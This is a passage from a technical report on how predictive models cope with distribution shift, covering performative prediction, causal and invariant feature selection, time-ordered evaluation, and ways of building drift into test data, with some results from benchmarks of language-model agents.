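Here μ is the natural strength of the link, ε is how strongly the world responds to the model, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Before deployment θ is 0, and the engineer correctly learns a weight of 0.2. Once the model is in use, the true weight becomes 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. Retraining on the new data gives 0.24, and deploying the retrained model moves the true weight to 0.248. Repeating this brings the weight towards 0.25, or μ/(1 − ε) in general, where retraining returns the same weight. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

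The data from before deployment are the same for every value of ε, so this is another case in which different worlds share the same past. Here, though, the engineer causes the divergence and can learn about ε by first deploying the model to a few people.

The weight with the smallest error is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33, which differs from the stable weight and overstates the link. Overstating the link strengthens the response, which makes the outcome more predictable and lowers the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. For the bank, this would mean exaggerating the risk of some applicants because their defaults then become easier to forecast, so low error is a poor goal for a model with that much influence.

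When ε is negative, a prediction makes its own outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts a jam there. If μ is 0.2 and ε is −1, deploying a weight of 0.2 changes the true weight to 0. Retraining then gives 0, and deploying that returns the true weight to 0.2, so the weight alternates between 0.2 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, and if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with no flat stretches). If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

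The same loop could occur with a hospital warning system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers systems that aim to prevent what they predict, for example in intensive care. Suppose a model learns that a certain sign precedes collapse. Staff treat patients who show the sign, and those patients recover. Prediction error rises because the warnings worked, and this prompts retraining. The sign looks harmless in the new data, so retraining lowers its weight, and staff stop acting on it.

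The worry long predates machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its title with the 2020 paper, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any widely read economic forecast must turn out wrong because people will act on it. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The stable weight of 0.25 is such a forecast.

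Unlike in the hospital and flu cases, the evidence for this cause includes no measured failure of a deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues offer proofs and a test of their theory that starts from a real dataset and simulates how people would respond.

### Agents that can look for the change

A predictor with fixed weights can't detect a change that begins after training ends, but a language-model agent might, because the model chooses actions and sees their results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models do. In each of 256 episodes, the agent makes 96 decisions, such as how to handle a late work order in a factory, in twelve batches of eight. Each case has eight measurements, of which three matter, and a hidden rule determines how good each of four possible actions is. Before every batch, the agent may invent test cases, called probes, and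 see the result of every action. After every batch, it sees how well its choices did.

The rule changes without warning after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. One of the three relevant measurements stops mattering, which corresponds to a link that vanishes, and another measurement takes its place. A second of the three keeps its importance, but its effect reverses, as U's does in month 31.

Scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for the best possible ones. Six models had learned enough before the change for their scores to fall, and they dropped 26.9 points on average in the first batch after it. Over the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The agent could in principle have avoided the first loss by repeating an old probe before the batch and seeing a different answer. A given model was generally more likely to identify the change in episodes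 where it repeated more probes.

The models identified reversals much less often than replacements, even though reversals harm a predictor more than vanished links do. When Wang and colleagues asked them to describe the rule before and after the change, the answers included 33.5% of the replacements and 10.8% of the reversals. In more than a third of episodes, the two descriptions were identical. In one factory episode, a rising output trend at first called for less intervention and later for more. GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in that trend, and the results pointed to the new direction. Its final answer still gave the old direction, although it had correctly identified the measurement that had been replaced.

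The rule change explains only part of the models' difficulty. Seven models scored an average of 5.3 points higher over whole episodes in a version of the benchmark where the rule never changes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points and GPT-6 Sol only 0.6, perhaps because GPT-6 Sol also ran far fewer probes when the rule stayed the same (57, compared with 99 when it changed). Forcing the models to probe more did not raise their average score. Leaving past cases visible helped most of them but lowered the score of Qwen3.8-27B, which almost never repeated a probe in that setting and whose old evidence had become misleading.

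*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) simplifies the test by changing which tools work. An agent handles scheduling requests over 90 turns with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which works at a time. The working group changes without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65, and calls to the other groups return only a failure message. Ye saved each session before the second and third changes and continued it in several ways, including one in which the working group stayed the same. Because these continuations share the same past, comparing those with and without the change isolates its effect.

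The table covers turns 41 to 65 and compares runs where the working group stays the same with runs where a group that has never worked before takes over. Each figure is an average over 16 runs, and a turn counts as complete if the agent used a working tool and followed the task's other rules.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new group | Turns with no working tool, new group |
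|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 13% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 66% | 34% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 60% | 39% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 39% | 57% |

When the change brought back a group that had worked earlier in the session, gpt-5.5 and mimo-v2.5 completed almost every turn.

The models failed in different ways. In some runs, deepseek-v4-pro settled on one group early and kept calling it after it had stopped working. gpt-5.5 kept calling several groups in the same turn, so it usually hit a working one but wasted many calls. Calling several groups at once resembles giving U a weight between 0 and 1, which limits the damage from a change but performs somewhat worse in every month without one.

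Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each agent by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so a perfect agent scores 1. The instruction raised gpt-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It barely changed the scores of mimo-v2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and gemini-3.5-flash-lite (0.25 to 0.32), which kept calling tools that had already failed.

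## Why features that were stable in the past may not stay stable

Retraining repairs a predictor only after a change has done some damage. Avoiding that damage requires choosing features that will stay predictive through changes nobody has seen yet. The main proposal is to keep only the features whose link to the outcome was the same in every past period, on the reasoning that a link that survived earlier changes should survive the next one. Several methods do this, but each relies on an assumption about the future that past data can't confirm.

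### Searching for features with a constant link

*Invariant causal prediction* looks for a set of features that explains the outcome in the same way under all conditions. The original 2016 method needed data already sorted into environments, such as different experiments. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, extended it to records in time order, where nobody knows when conditions changed. They call a subset of features *invariant* if one linear formula, with the same weights and the same noise variance, fits the outcome throughout the record, however the features' own distributions change.

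1. Choose a subset of the features and fit it to the whole record by least squares.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and the fitted outcomes.
3. Cut the record into blocks of time, regress the residuals on the features within each block, and compare the slopes and the leftover noise between blocks.
4. Repeat the comparison on simulated noise to see how large a difference chance alone produces, and reject the subset if the real difference is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.
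5. Do this for every subset, including the empty one, and keep only the features that belong to every accepted subset.

The regression in step 3 is necessary because residuals can look steady while a weight reverses sign. Pfister and colleagues give the example of a weight that is 1 for the first 100 observations and −1 for the next 100. Fitting least squares to the whole record gives an estimated weight of about 0, and the residuals have the same spread in both halves. Regressing them on the feature gives a slope of 1 in the first half and −1 in the second.

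To see how step 5 works, suppose that S causes Y and Y causes U:

Y = S + noise, and U = Y + further noise.

Both noises have variance 1. The variance of S is 1 in the first half of the record and 4 in the second.

| Subset | Weights, first half | Weights, second half | Noise variance, first and second half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | none | none | 2 and 5 | rejected |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | accepted |
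| U | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | rejected |
| S and U | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | accepted |

Only S belongs to both accepted subsets, so the search returns S. It discards U, even though adding U to S halves the error and the formula combining them never changed.

If an invariant subset exists and the tests allow a 5% error rate, every feature the search returns belongs to that subset with at least 95% probability. The guarantee doesn't cover features that the search leaves out. Pfister and colleagues also show that the invariant subset consists of the direct causes of Y under certain conditions, mainly that nothing interferes with the equation for Y itself, however much the features change.

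*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) applies this kind of search to the survival times of hospital patients, grouping them by number of illnesses rather than by period. An ordinary regression linked every feature except race to survival, but the full set of features was not invariant. Cancer and age were the only features in every accepted subset, so the search returned those two.

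In the two-feature model, where S and U both enter the equation for Y and their distributions never change, the search returns no features. If g is constant during the training window, the distribution of Y is constant too, so the empty subset passes the test and no feature can belong to every accepted subset. If g drifts steadily, every subset fails. Even S fails on its own, because the residuals then contain g(t)U, whose variance changes with g. Pfister and colleagues expect an empty result in both cases and regard it as correct but uninformative.

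### Keeping the constant part and refitting the rest

The search fails under steady drift because it requires a subset that accounts for everything except constant noise. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, drop that requirement and divide the weights instead:

weights at time t = constant part + part that changes with t.

One method splits the history into short windows and looks for combinations of features that are uncorrelated with one another in every window. A combination can be a single feature or, for example, the sum of two. The method estimates each combination's weight in each window and checks whether that weight stays the same. It fits the constant weights to the entire history and the others only to a short recent window.

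When g drifts, this method can keep S and refit U, provided the variances of S and U differ in at least one window. If the variances are always equal, as in the original two-feature model, S + U and S − U are also uncorrelated, so the correlations don't identify S and U as the combinations to use.

Splitting a model into constant and changing parts leaves fewer weights to learn from scarce recent data. In one simulation, Lazzaretto and colleagues used ten features, seven combinations of which had constant effects, with 6,000 historical observations and recent windows of 30. Fitting all ten weights to the recent window gives an excess error of at least 10/30, or 0.33, in units of the noise variance. Learning the seven constant weights from the historical data and only the other three from the recent window gives an excess error on the order of 7/6,000 + 3/30, or 0.10.

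When no recent outcomes are available, the method uses the constant part alone. In the simulation, this explained less variance than ordinary least squares in the historical data, but more once the changing weights had moved outside their historical range. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that the constant part is the best choice against the worst possible behaviour of the rest, assuming that the division found in the past between the constant and changing parts also holds in the future.

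Late-onset divergence breaks this assumption. While g is flat, the weight of U passes the check for constancy, so invariant subspace decomposition puts U in the constant part and returns the ordinary least-squares weights. It therefore keeps both features, while invariant causal prediction, given the same training months, keeps neither. Neither method can separate S from U, because each gives the same result in any two worlds with identical training data.

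### Checking a model that is already trained

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, introduced a method in July 2026 that needs no retraining. It requires a trained predictor and data from at least three environments, which can be hospitals or periods of time. One environment serves as the reference. For each feature, the method replaces the values in another environment with random draws from the reference environment and records how far the predictions move on average. It repeats this for every other environment and computes the *normalised sensitivity ratio*:

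ratio = variance of the average movements across environments ÷ (their mean)².

According to the theorem, the ratio is zero for causal features and positive for spurious ones, which predict the outcome without causing it. The theorem assumes a linear model in which the causal features have the same distribution in every environment. Each environment shifts all the spurious features by the same amount, and the environments can't all be the same distance from the reference. In simulations that met these conditions, with at least five environments and shifts at least as large as the ordinary noise, the ratio separated the two groups perfectly. Small shifts are much harder to detect, because once they are small compared with the noise, halving them reduces the ratio to about a sixteenth.

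The method relies mainly on its assumption about causal features. In a linear predictor, replacing a feature's values changes the prediction by the size of the feature's weight times the average distance between the old and new values. The weight cancels out of the ratio, which then depends only on the feature's distribution in each environment, not on the outcome. In effect, the method detects features whose distributions shift unevenly, and it identifies causes only where their distributions don't shift.

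In the two-feature model, the ratio is zero for both S and U, however much g varies. In the example where S causes Y, the method would label S as spurious if the variance of S kept changing by different amounts. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the method can misclassify causal features when their distributions shift.

They also tested it on 17,379 records from a bike-sharing scheme, divided into five groups of months. They used domain knowledge to label eight of the twelve features as causal. The best versions placed six of these eight among their top seven features, while seven random picks would include 4.7 on average. However, the data did not meet the assumption, because temperature is one of the features they labeled causal and its average shifted by 6.2 to 9.4 °C across the groups. On a second dataset, about wine quality, the AUC for ranking causal features above the others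 ranged from 0.44 to 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Shifts in new directions

*Anchor regression* has a more modest aim than finding causes. It looks for weights that still predict well if the shifts seen in training recur with greater strength. When environments differ in the average values of their features, it minimises

average squared error + (γ − 1) × average over environments of (mean residual)².

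With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises weights whose predictions are too high in one environment and too low in another. A related method, DRIG, also uses changes in the features' variances.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies prediction when future shifts don't resemble past ones. In its model, the true weights are constant and each environment adds its own shift to the features. Hidden causes may affect both the features and the outcome, so least squares may not find the true weights. The paper proves that the training data determine the true weights only along the directions in which the features shifted. If temperature varied between environments and humidity did not, the data can determine temperature's true weight without determining humidity's.

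They tested the consequences using measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined untreated cells with cells in which one of the predictor genes had been knocked out. The test sets contained varying shares of cells with a different predictor gene knocked out, which shifted the features in a direction absent from training.

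When every test cell had the same gene knocked out as in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When some test cells had a different gene knocked out, both did worse than ordinary least squares. As the share of such cells grew, both methods fell further behind the predictor that Kostin and colleagues propose.

That predictor takes into account every set of true weights that fits the training data, up to a size limit that the engineer chooses. It then minimises the error in the worst combination of true weights and future shift. The simplest case is a single feature with variance 1 that never shifted in training. Let b be its least-squares weight, assumed positive, C the largest size that its true weight could have, and v the largest mean squared shift expected in future. Apart from a constant, the worst-case error of a weight w between 0 and b is

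(b − w)² + v(C + w)².

The first term is the cost of moving away from the weight that works best without a shift. The second is the error added when a shift multiplies the gap between w and the true weight, which could be as low as −C. The best choice is w = (b − vC)/(1 + v), or 0 if that is negative. With b = 1 and C = 2, the weight falls from 1 when v is 0 to 0.4 when v is 0.25, and reaches 0 when v is 0.5. For large shifts in new directions, the predictor stops using the feature. In the gene data, the predictor's error stayed relatively stable as the test shifts grew stronger, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose significantly. C and v can't be estimated from the training data, because both concern conditions absent from it.

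Past stability is a limited basis for choosing features because the data can only show that a link held under the kinds of change that occurred during training. Protection against any other kind requires an assumption, such as that future shifts are bounded or that the equation for Y will never change. Kostin and colleagues also make the second assumption, so even their worst case does not include a reversal of g.

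### Tests on records that change over time

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested whether learning stable features helps on real data. Their benchmark contains six prediction tasks built from photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers. They trained 13 methods on earlier data, scored them on later data, and reported an average performance drop of 20%. For ordinary training, the scores in the table below fall by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values. The benchmark includes only datasets with a substantial drop, so neither figure is an estimate for data in general.

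Methods that learn stable features usually need to know which environment each example comes from. Yao and colleagues adapted three such methods to use overlapping windows of time as environments. CORAL-T makes the network's internal features vary together in similar ways in every window. IRM-T looks for internal features for which the same final layer is best in every window. GroupDRO-T concentrates training on the windows where the error is highest. The scores are percentages, with AUC used for deaths in hospital and accuracy for the other tasks.

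| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later | CORAL-T, later | IRM-T, later | GroupDRO-T, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.1 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 56.1 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| News categories | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
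| Categories of research papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 39.1 |

The methods beat ordinary training in four of the 18 comparisons. Three of those were on deaths in hospital, where the results of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs. Kostin and colleagues' result suggests that the methods may have won so rarely because the later shifts ran in directions the training windows did not contain, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

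Later work has changed the interpretation of the loss more than the ranking of the methods. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out that accuracy can also fall because later data are harder to predict. To account for this, they divided each model's accuracy on later periods by that of a model trained on those periods. One model's accuracy on the Yearbook photographs fell around 1970, from 99% within the training period to 77% afterwards, but that was still about 90% of what the newer models achieved. The newer models must have scored about 86%, so 13 of the 22 lost points can be attributed to harder photographs and 9 to the age of the model.

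This ratio makes old models look better than they are, because guessing already scores about 50% on this task. The old model's lead over guessing was about three-quarters of the newer models' lead. If the newer models had too little data to reach their best accuracy, the comparison would also overstate how hard the later photographs are.

Iovine and colleagues also retrained CORAL and ordinary models. CORAL was less accurate than the ordinary models on later data for both the satellite images (24.8% against 25.7%) and the photographs (87.5% against 91.8%). Its ratios were also slightly lower, so it showed no advantage even after allowing for harder data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) refits the final layer of networks trained with Wild-Time's methods, including CORAL and IRM. Its results suggest that some correctable shift remains even after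 those methods are applied.

### Trusting a cause beyond the data

Knowing what causes the outcome can justify trusting some features more than their record alone would. If a feature is a direct cause of the outcome, the equation that determines the outcome doesn't change, and the predictor includes the other causes, then new software, news coverage or a different mix of patients can't alter the feature's link to the outcome. This knowledge can come from outside the data, which answers the objection that training data give no grounds for preferring S to U.

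In the example where S causes Y and Y causes U, suppose the device recording U begins to read 2 units too high, a fault that never occurred in training. The error of the predictor using both features rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while the error with S alone stays at 1. The search found S only because the variance of S changed during training, but the causal assumption implies that the predictor using S alone is also protected against this kind of fault.

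A researcher who knows some of the causes can build them into the search. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* includes known causes in every subset, which also reduces the number of tests. How much to trust the causes depends on the subject, since the physics of air will be the same next year but a company can change its prices. In the two-feature model, U enters the equation for Y directly, but its weight still reverses in the late-onset example.

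Evidence from prediction tasks weighs against using only causal features. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors using only causal features with predictors using every feature on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The predictors with every feature were more accurate on all 16 tasks, both in the domain they were trained in and in a new one. The causal predictors lost no less accuracy when they moved to the new domain. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data either failed to run or chose features that did no better than the researchers' own selection.

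*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what this implies. The links between several causal features and the outcome changed across domains, while some non-causal features had stable links. On this reading, the tasks violated the assumptions behind causal prediction, so they were a poor test of whether it works when those assumptions hold. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't check the assumptions for a future period. Nastl and Hardt tested new domains rather than later periods, so their results apply to drift only by analogy.

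Discarding a feature also reduces accuracy immediately. In the example with the faulty device, using U lowers the error by 0.5 in every month before the fault and raises it by 0.5 in every month after it. Dropping U from the start therefore lowers the total error only if the faulty months outnumber the good ones. If the device reads less than about 1.4 units too high, the predictor that uses both features is still more accurate after the fault.

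## How to build tests for the three kinds of shift

Whether to keep a feature depends partly on how much it would worsen predictions under each kind of shift, which a test can measure. Testing should start with real data in time order, because they contain changes that actually happened. They rarely contain a late-onset divergence at a date that suits the test, though, so an engineer also has to add artificial shifts to data.

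### Splitting real data by time

In a *time-ordered split*, every test example is later than every training example. Switching to this kind of split can lower scores a lot. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, studied models that read the raw bytes of encrypted network traffic and guess which of five kinds of service produced it. Using about eleven months of data, they first split the traffic at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They then trained the same models on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested them on traffic from that day on. They scored the models by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over the classes.

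| Model | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 93.9% | 74.6% |
| YaTC | 89.5% | 74.9% |
| NetMamba | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| SEROA, the researchers' own method | 94.4% | 82.2% |

The random split would also mislead anyone choosing between these models. ET-BERT leads the other two existing models by more than three points on the random split, but all three score about the same on later traffic. SEROA, which learns to ignore the bytes that vary most over time, beats ET-BERT by half a point on the random split and by almost eight points on later traffic.

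The true loss may be larger than the table shows, because Liu and colleagues kept only the 89 of 120 application types with enough traffic on both sides of the cutoff. The test therefore leaves out applications that appeared or vanished around that date. But some low scores in the study have causes other than drift. When the researchers froze the pretrained part of the three existing models and trained only a final classifier, scores on later traffic fell to between 21% and 50%, but the same frozen models scored only 24% to 55% on the random split.

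A single cutoff gives a single measurement, which may not be typical. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random and time-ordered splits for three programs that predict clicks. With one cutoff, the random split raised AUC by about 0.014 for all three. With another, the difference was below 0.001 and had no consistent direction. For the simplest program, a logistic regression, the random split roughly halved calibration error at both cutoffs. Because the difference between splits can depend on the cutoff, an engineer with a long record should repeat the test at several. The drift matrix of Holzinger and Colletti repeats it at every possible cutoff.

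Time-ordered splits can change which kind of model looks best. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) introduced the eight industrial datasets that Cai and Ye later used, and compared four models on three time-ordered splits and three random splits of the same sizes. On most of the datasets, XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on the time-ordered splits. TabR, which predicts from similar training cases, beat a plain network on two datasets when the split was random, but trailed it on both with the benchmark's standard time-ordered split. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may exploit time-based leakage in random splits, and that retrieving similar cases works less well over time because old cases become a poor guide to new ones, but they did not test either explanation.

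Few older benchmarks can be used to test for drift over time. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from earlier comparisons of tabular models and judged that 53 of the usable ones might contain such drift. Only 15 came with timestamps.

Repeating a random split with different random draws doesn't make it a test for shift. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used records taken every second aboard a ship. Across ten random splits, all six models had similar training and test scores. When the data were split by time, the ranking of the two families of models reversed, and the tree-based models scored far lower in testing than in training. Because the readings were one second apart, a random split put a near copy of almost every test case into the training set.

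Random-split scores can be a bad guide even when choosing settings for one kind of model. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports tests of 112 configurations, whose median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on new devices and 0.532 on new people. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher random-split scores tended to score lower on new devices and new people. These shifts were not over time, but the results support the same rule of reporting a random-split score only as an upper limit, and the click study shows that even this limit is approximate.

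A record can have more than one date, so the choice of which date to sort by also matters. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) first sorted clinical trials by start date. The data included only trials that had ended, so those that had started most recently were all short, and they also tended to be small. Sorting by completion date made the training and test sets more alike. The drawback is that a long trial in the test set may have begun before the training trials reported their outcomes, so a real forecast made at its start could not have used them. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for recommender systems, automates some basic checks, such as whether the training and test periods overlap and whether any example appears in both.

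### Choosing the validation data

With a time-ordered test, engineers still have to decide how to divide the earlier data. Most training programs need part of it as a validation set, for choosing a model's settings and deciding when to stop training. TabReD uses the last stretch before the test period for validation. Cai and Ye found that dividing the earlier data at random instead improved results on the later test data by an average of 2.17% over eleven methods.

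Their random split covers only data from before the cutoff. The test period still comes after all the data used to develop the model, so the result doesn't justify the kind of random split that inflated the traffic scores.

Cai and Ye traced the gain to two causes. The first is *training lag*, the time between the training data and the test period. Holding out the latest data for validation keeps the most relevant examples out of training. Using training data closer to the test period, with the validation and test sets unchanged, raised scores by an average of 1.62% across three methods. The second is *validation bias*, which arises when the validation data are closer in time to the training data than the test data are, so settings that work on the validation data may fail over the longer gap. Reducing this bias, with the training and test sets unchanged, raised scores by 0.59%.

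The drifting weight g(t) = 1 − t/48 illustrates both. Suppose the test covers months 25 to 30.

| Training months | Validation months | Excess error in validation | Excess error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | 19–24 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 7–24 | 1–6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the usual split, the training data are on average 12 months older than the validation data and 18 months older than the test data. Training on the later months and validating on the earliest ones puts both the validation and test data an average of 12 months from the training data. The test error falls by more than half, and the validation error now matches it.

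Cai and Ye's recommended split works in this way. Validating on earlier rather than later data lowered performance by 0.91%, less than the gain from removing the lag. Overall, the new split improved on TabReD's by 2.18% and random validation by 2.17%, but the new split gave much steadier results. The standard deviation of its scores was 17% higher than with TabReD's split, compared with 154% higher for random validation. Much of the increase under random validation comes from two tree-based programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, whose standard deviations rose by 456% and 616%. For three of the eleven methods, including the plain network, random validation gave the steadier scores.

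Validating on the earliest months is reasonable for choosing a model's settings, but it can be badly misleading when choosing features. In the example, the predictor trained on months 7 to 24 gives U a weight of 0.68. U lowers the error by 0.80 in months 1 to 6 but by only 0.12 in months 25 to 30. The excess error with U depends on the distance between the learned weight and the true one, which is the same in both periods. The gain from U also depends on the size of the true weight, which is largest in the earliest months. Decisions about features therefore need the latest months before the cutoff.

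No arrangement of the earlier data reveals a late-onset divergence, because every possible validation set comes from before the onset.

### Building shifts into data

An engineer who tests for late-onset divergence on real data alone needs a record with a known break and has to place the cutoff just before it. Such records exist, including those of the hospital that replaced its software in 2008, but each has only one break, on one date and in one set of features. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that in most real data nobody knows when the drifts occurred. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) uses real streams with marked drift points but finds that some have long stationary periods or only weak shifts, so it adds synthetic streams.

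In a fully synthetic stream, the designer writes the rule that produces the outcomes and changes it on a chosen date. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) gives exact recipes for such streams, three of which resemble the shifts in this report.

- For continuous change, the centres of clusters of points move by 0.0001 with every example, over 100,000 examples.
- For recurring change, three random decision trees take turns at labelling the data. Each labels 5,000 examples at a time and has four turns.
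- For abrupt change, a stream of 30,000 artificial loan applications switches to a new labelling rule after every 7,500. The applications themselves keep the same distribution, so this is pure concept shift.

These streams are designed for models that keep learning. To turn the loan stream into a late-onset test, the engineer has to fit and validate the predictor within the first 7,500 examples and then freeze its weights.

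Another approach is to alter part of a real dataset. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes a procedure that shuffles the data to remove any existing drift, then injects a change at a random point. Repeating this produces many test datasets with known onsets. Shuffling also removes seasonal cycles, so the method suits late-onset tests but not seasonal ones.

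An engineer can remove a feature's link to the outcome in a chosen month by shuffling the feature's values among that month's cases, or reverse the link by reflecting the values about their mean. Both operations preserve the feature's mean and variance, but they also change its correlations with the other features, which a real shift might not do.

The designer also has to decide which changes are worth testing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that no predictor can do well in every possible future condition if those conditions include arbitrary outcomes. The designer therefore has to specify a plausible family of conditions. Real records give some guidance. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, identifies continuous drift in real streams, for example from ageing sensors, as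 well as sudden change points, periodic drift and random walks, which have no fixed direction or period. A random walk would make a useful fourth shape for g, because neither a trend term nor a calendar term can predict it.

### The settings to fix

Each kind of shift needs its own settings, and a result means little unless the designer reports them.

| Setting | Steady drift | Seasonal cycle | Late-onset divergence |
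|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Before or during the training window | Before the training window | After the validation period |
| Speed | Change in the weight per month | Period, such as a week or a year | Length of the changeover, from one step to several months |
| Size | Total change, and whether it levels off | Height and shape of the swing | How far the link weakens, or whether it reverses |
| Position of the window | Length of the window and its distance from the test | Phase at the start, and number of cycles covered | Time from the cutoff to the onset |

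For all three kinds of shift, the designer also chooses the affected feature or group of features, the number of examples per month, the amount of noise, and whether P(X) changes at the same time. The learned weight depends on the phase of a seasonal cycle whenever the window covers only part of the cycle, and the phase is easy to overlook.

CaDrift, the generator that Barboza and colleagues used to compare the causes of drift, has most of these settings. The user supplies a causal graph and a schedule that gives the type, starting point and length of each drift. A drift that lasts one example is abrupt. During a longer drift, the graph's equations can change slightly with every example, or the generator can draw some examples from the old equations and some from the new. Restoring an earlier set of equations produces a recurring concept.

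CaDrift also makes neighbouring examples resemble each other, as they do in most real records. The noise on each variable carries over from one example to the next:

noise at t = ρ × noise at t − 1 + fresh noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Variables without causes in the model follow a moving average of random draws. A further term, A sin(2πt/T + φ), adds a season with height A, period T and phase φ. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, the paper that introduced the generator, checked five features and the outcome for correlation over time. They found none without the carried-over noise and the moving average, and found it in all six variables with both. Several popular older generators produce no such correlation.

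CaDrift's seasonal term raises and lowers the value of a variable but leaves the equations that link the variables unchanged, so it doesn't make a feature's weight seasonal. To make a weight swing like U's, the user has to schedule a series of recurring drifts.

The settings can decide which method scores higher. In one CaDrift stream, each concept lasted 500 examples. A version of TabPFN that relies on the latest 1,000 examples scored 69%, while a random forest that adapts to drift scored 88%. Barboza and colleagues attribute TabPFN's lower score to its window, which mixed two concepts. In another stream with ten features, TabPFN scored 86% and the forest 67%. A designer who reports only one stream can unintentionally favour either method, so it is better to draw the settings at random from stated ranges and report the spread of results.

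### The procedure

1. Sort the cases by the date on which the predictor would have had to make each prediction. Remove any feature value that became available only after that date.
2. Divide the record into fitting, validation and test periods, in that order.
3. Ask someone who will not select features to draw the shifts from the agreed ranges and build them into the data. Include runs without any shift.
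4. Give the people who select features only the data up to the end of the validation period.
5. Fit the predictor with all the candidate features, then again without each one in turn, refitting the other weights every time.
6. For every period, subtract the error with the feature from the error without it. The result is the feature's gain in that period.
7. Select features from the validation gains and record the choice. Then compute the gains for the test periods, once.
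8. Repeat with new draws.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate because anyone who knows which feature will reverse can drop it, and the test then measures their knowledge rather than their method. Less obviously, a team that sees the test gains, changes its selection rule and runs the same test again is fitting the rule to those particular shifts. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes the same problem in drift detectors, whose developers often tune them on the data they report results for. Its remedy is to tune on all the datasets but one and evaluate on the remaining one. The selectors may know the ranges, since a real engineer also has some idea of what can go wrong, but they should not know what was drawn from them.

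Step 5 refits the other weights because correlated features can stand in for each other. But if two features carry the same information, dropping either one changes little, which can hide how heavily the predictor depends on the pair. The test should therefore also drop all features from a shared source together, such as every column from one hospital database.

The comparison has to cover every period because two predictors with different features can give similar results until a shift occurs. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes models trained on different subsets of the features that performed alike on standard tests but diverged systematically under distribution shift.

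### One test with three changing features

The two-feature model extends easily to a test of all three shifts at once. Let

Y = aS + g₁(t)L + g₂(t)D + g₃(t)C + noise,

where all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The weight of L is 1 through month 30 and −1 afterwards. The weight of D drifts as 1 − t/48. The weight of C follows the yearly cycle cos(2πt/12). An engineer fits the predictor on months 1 to 18, validates it on months 19 to 24 and tests it on months 25 to 48.

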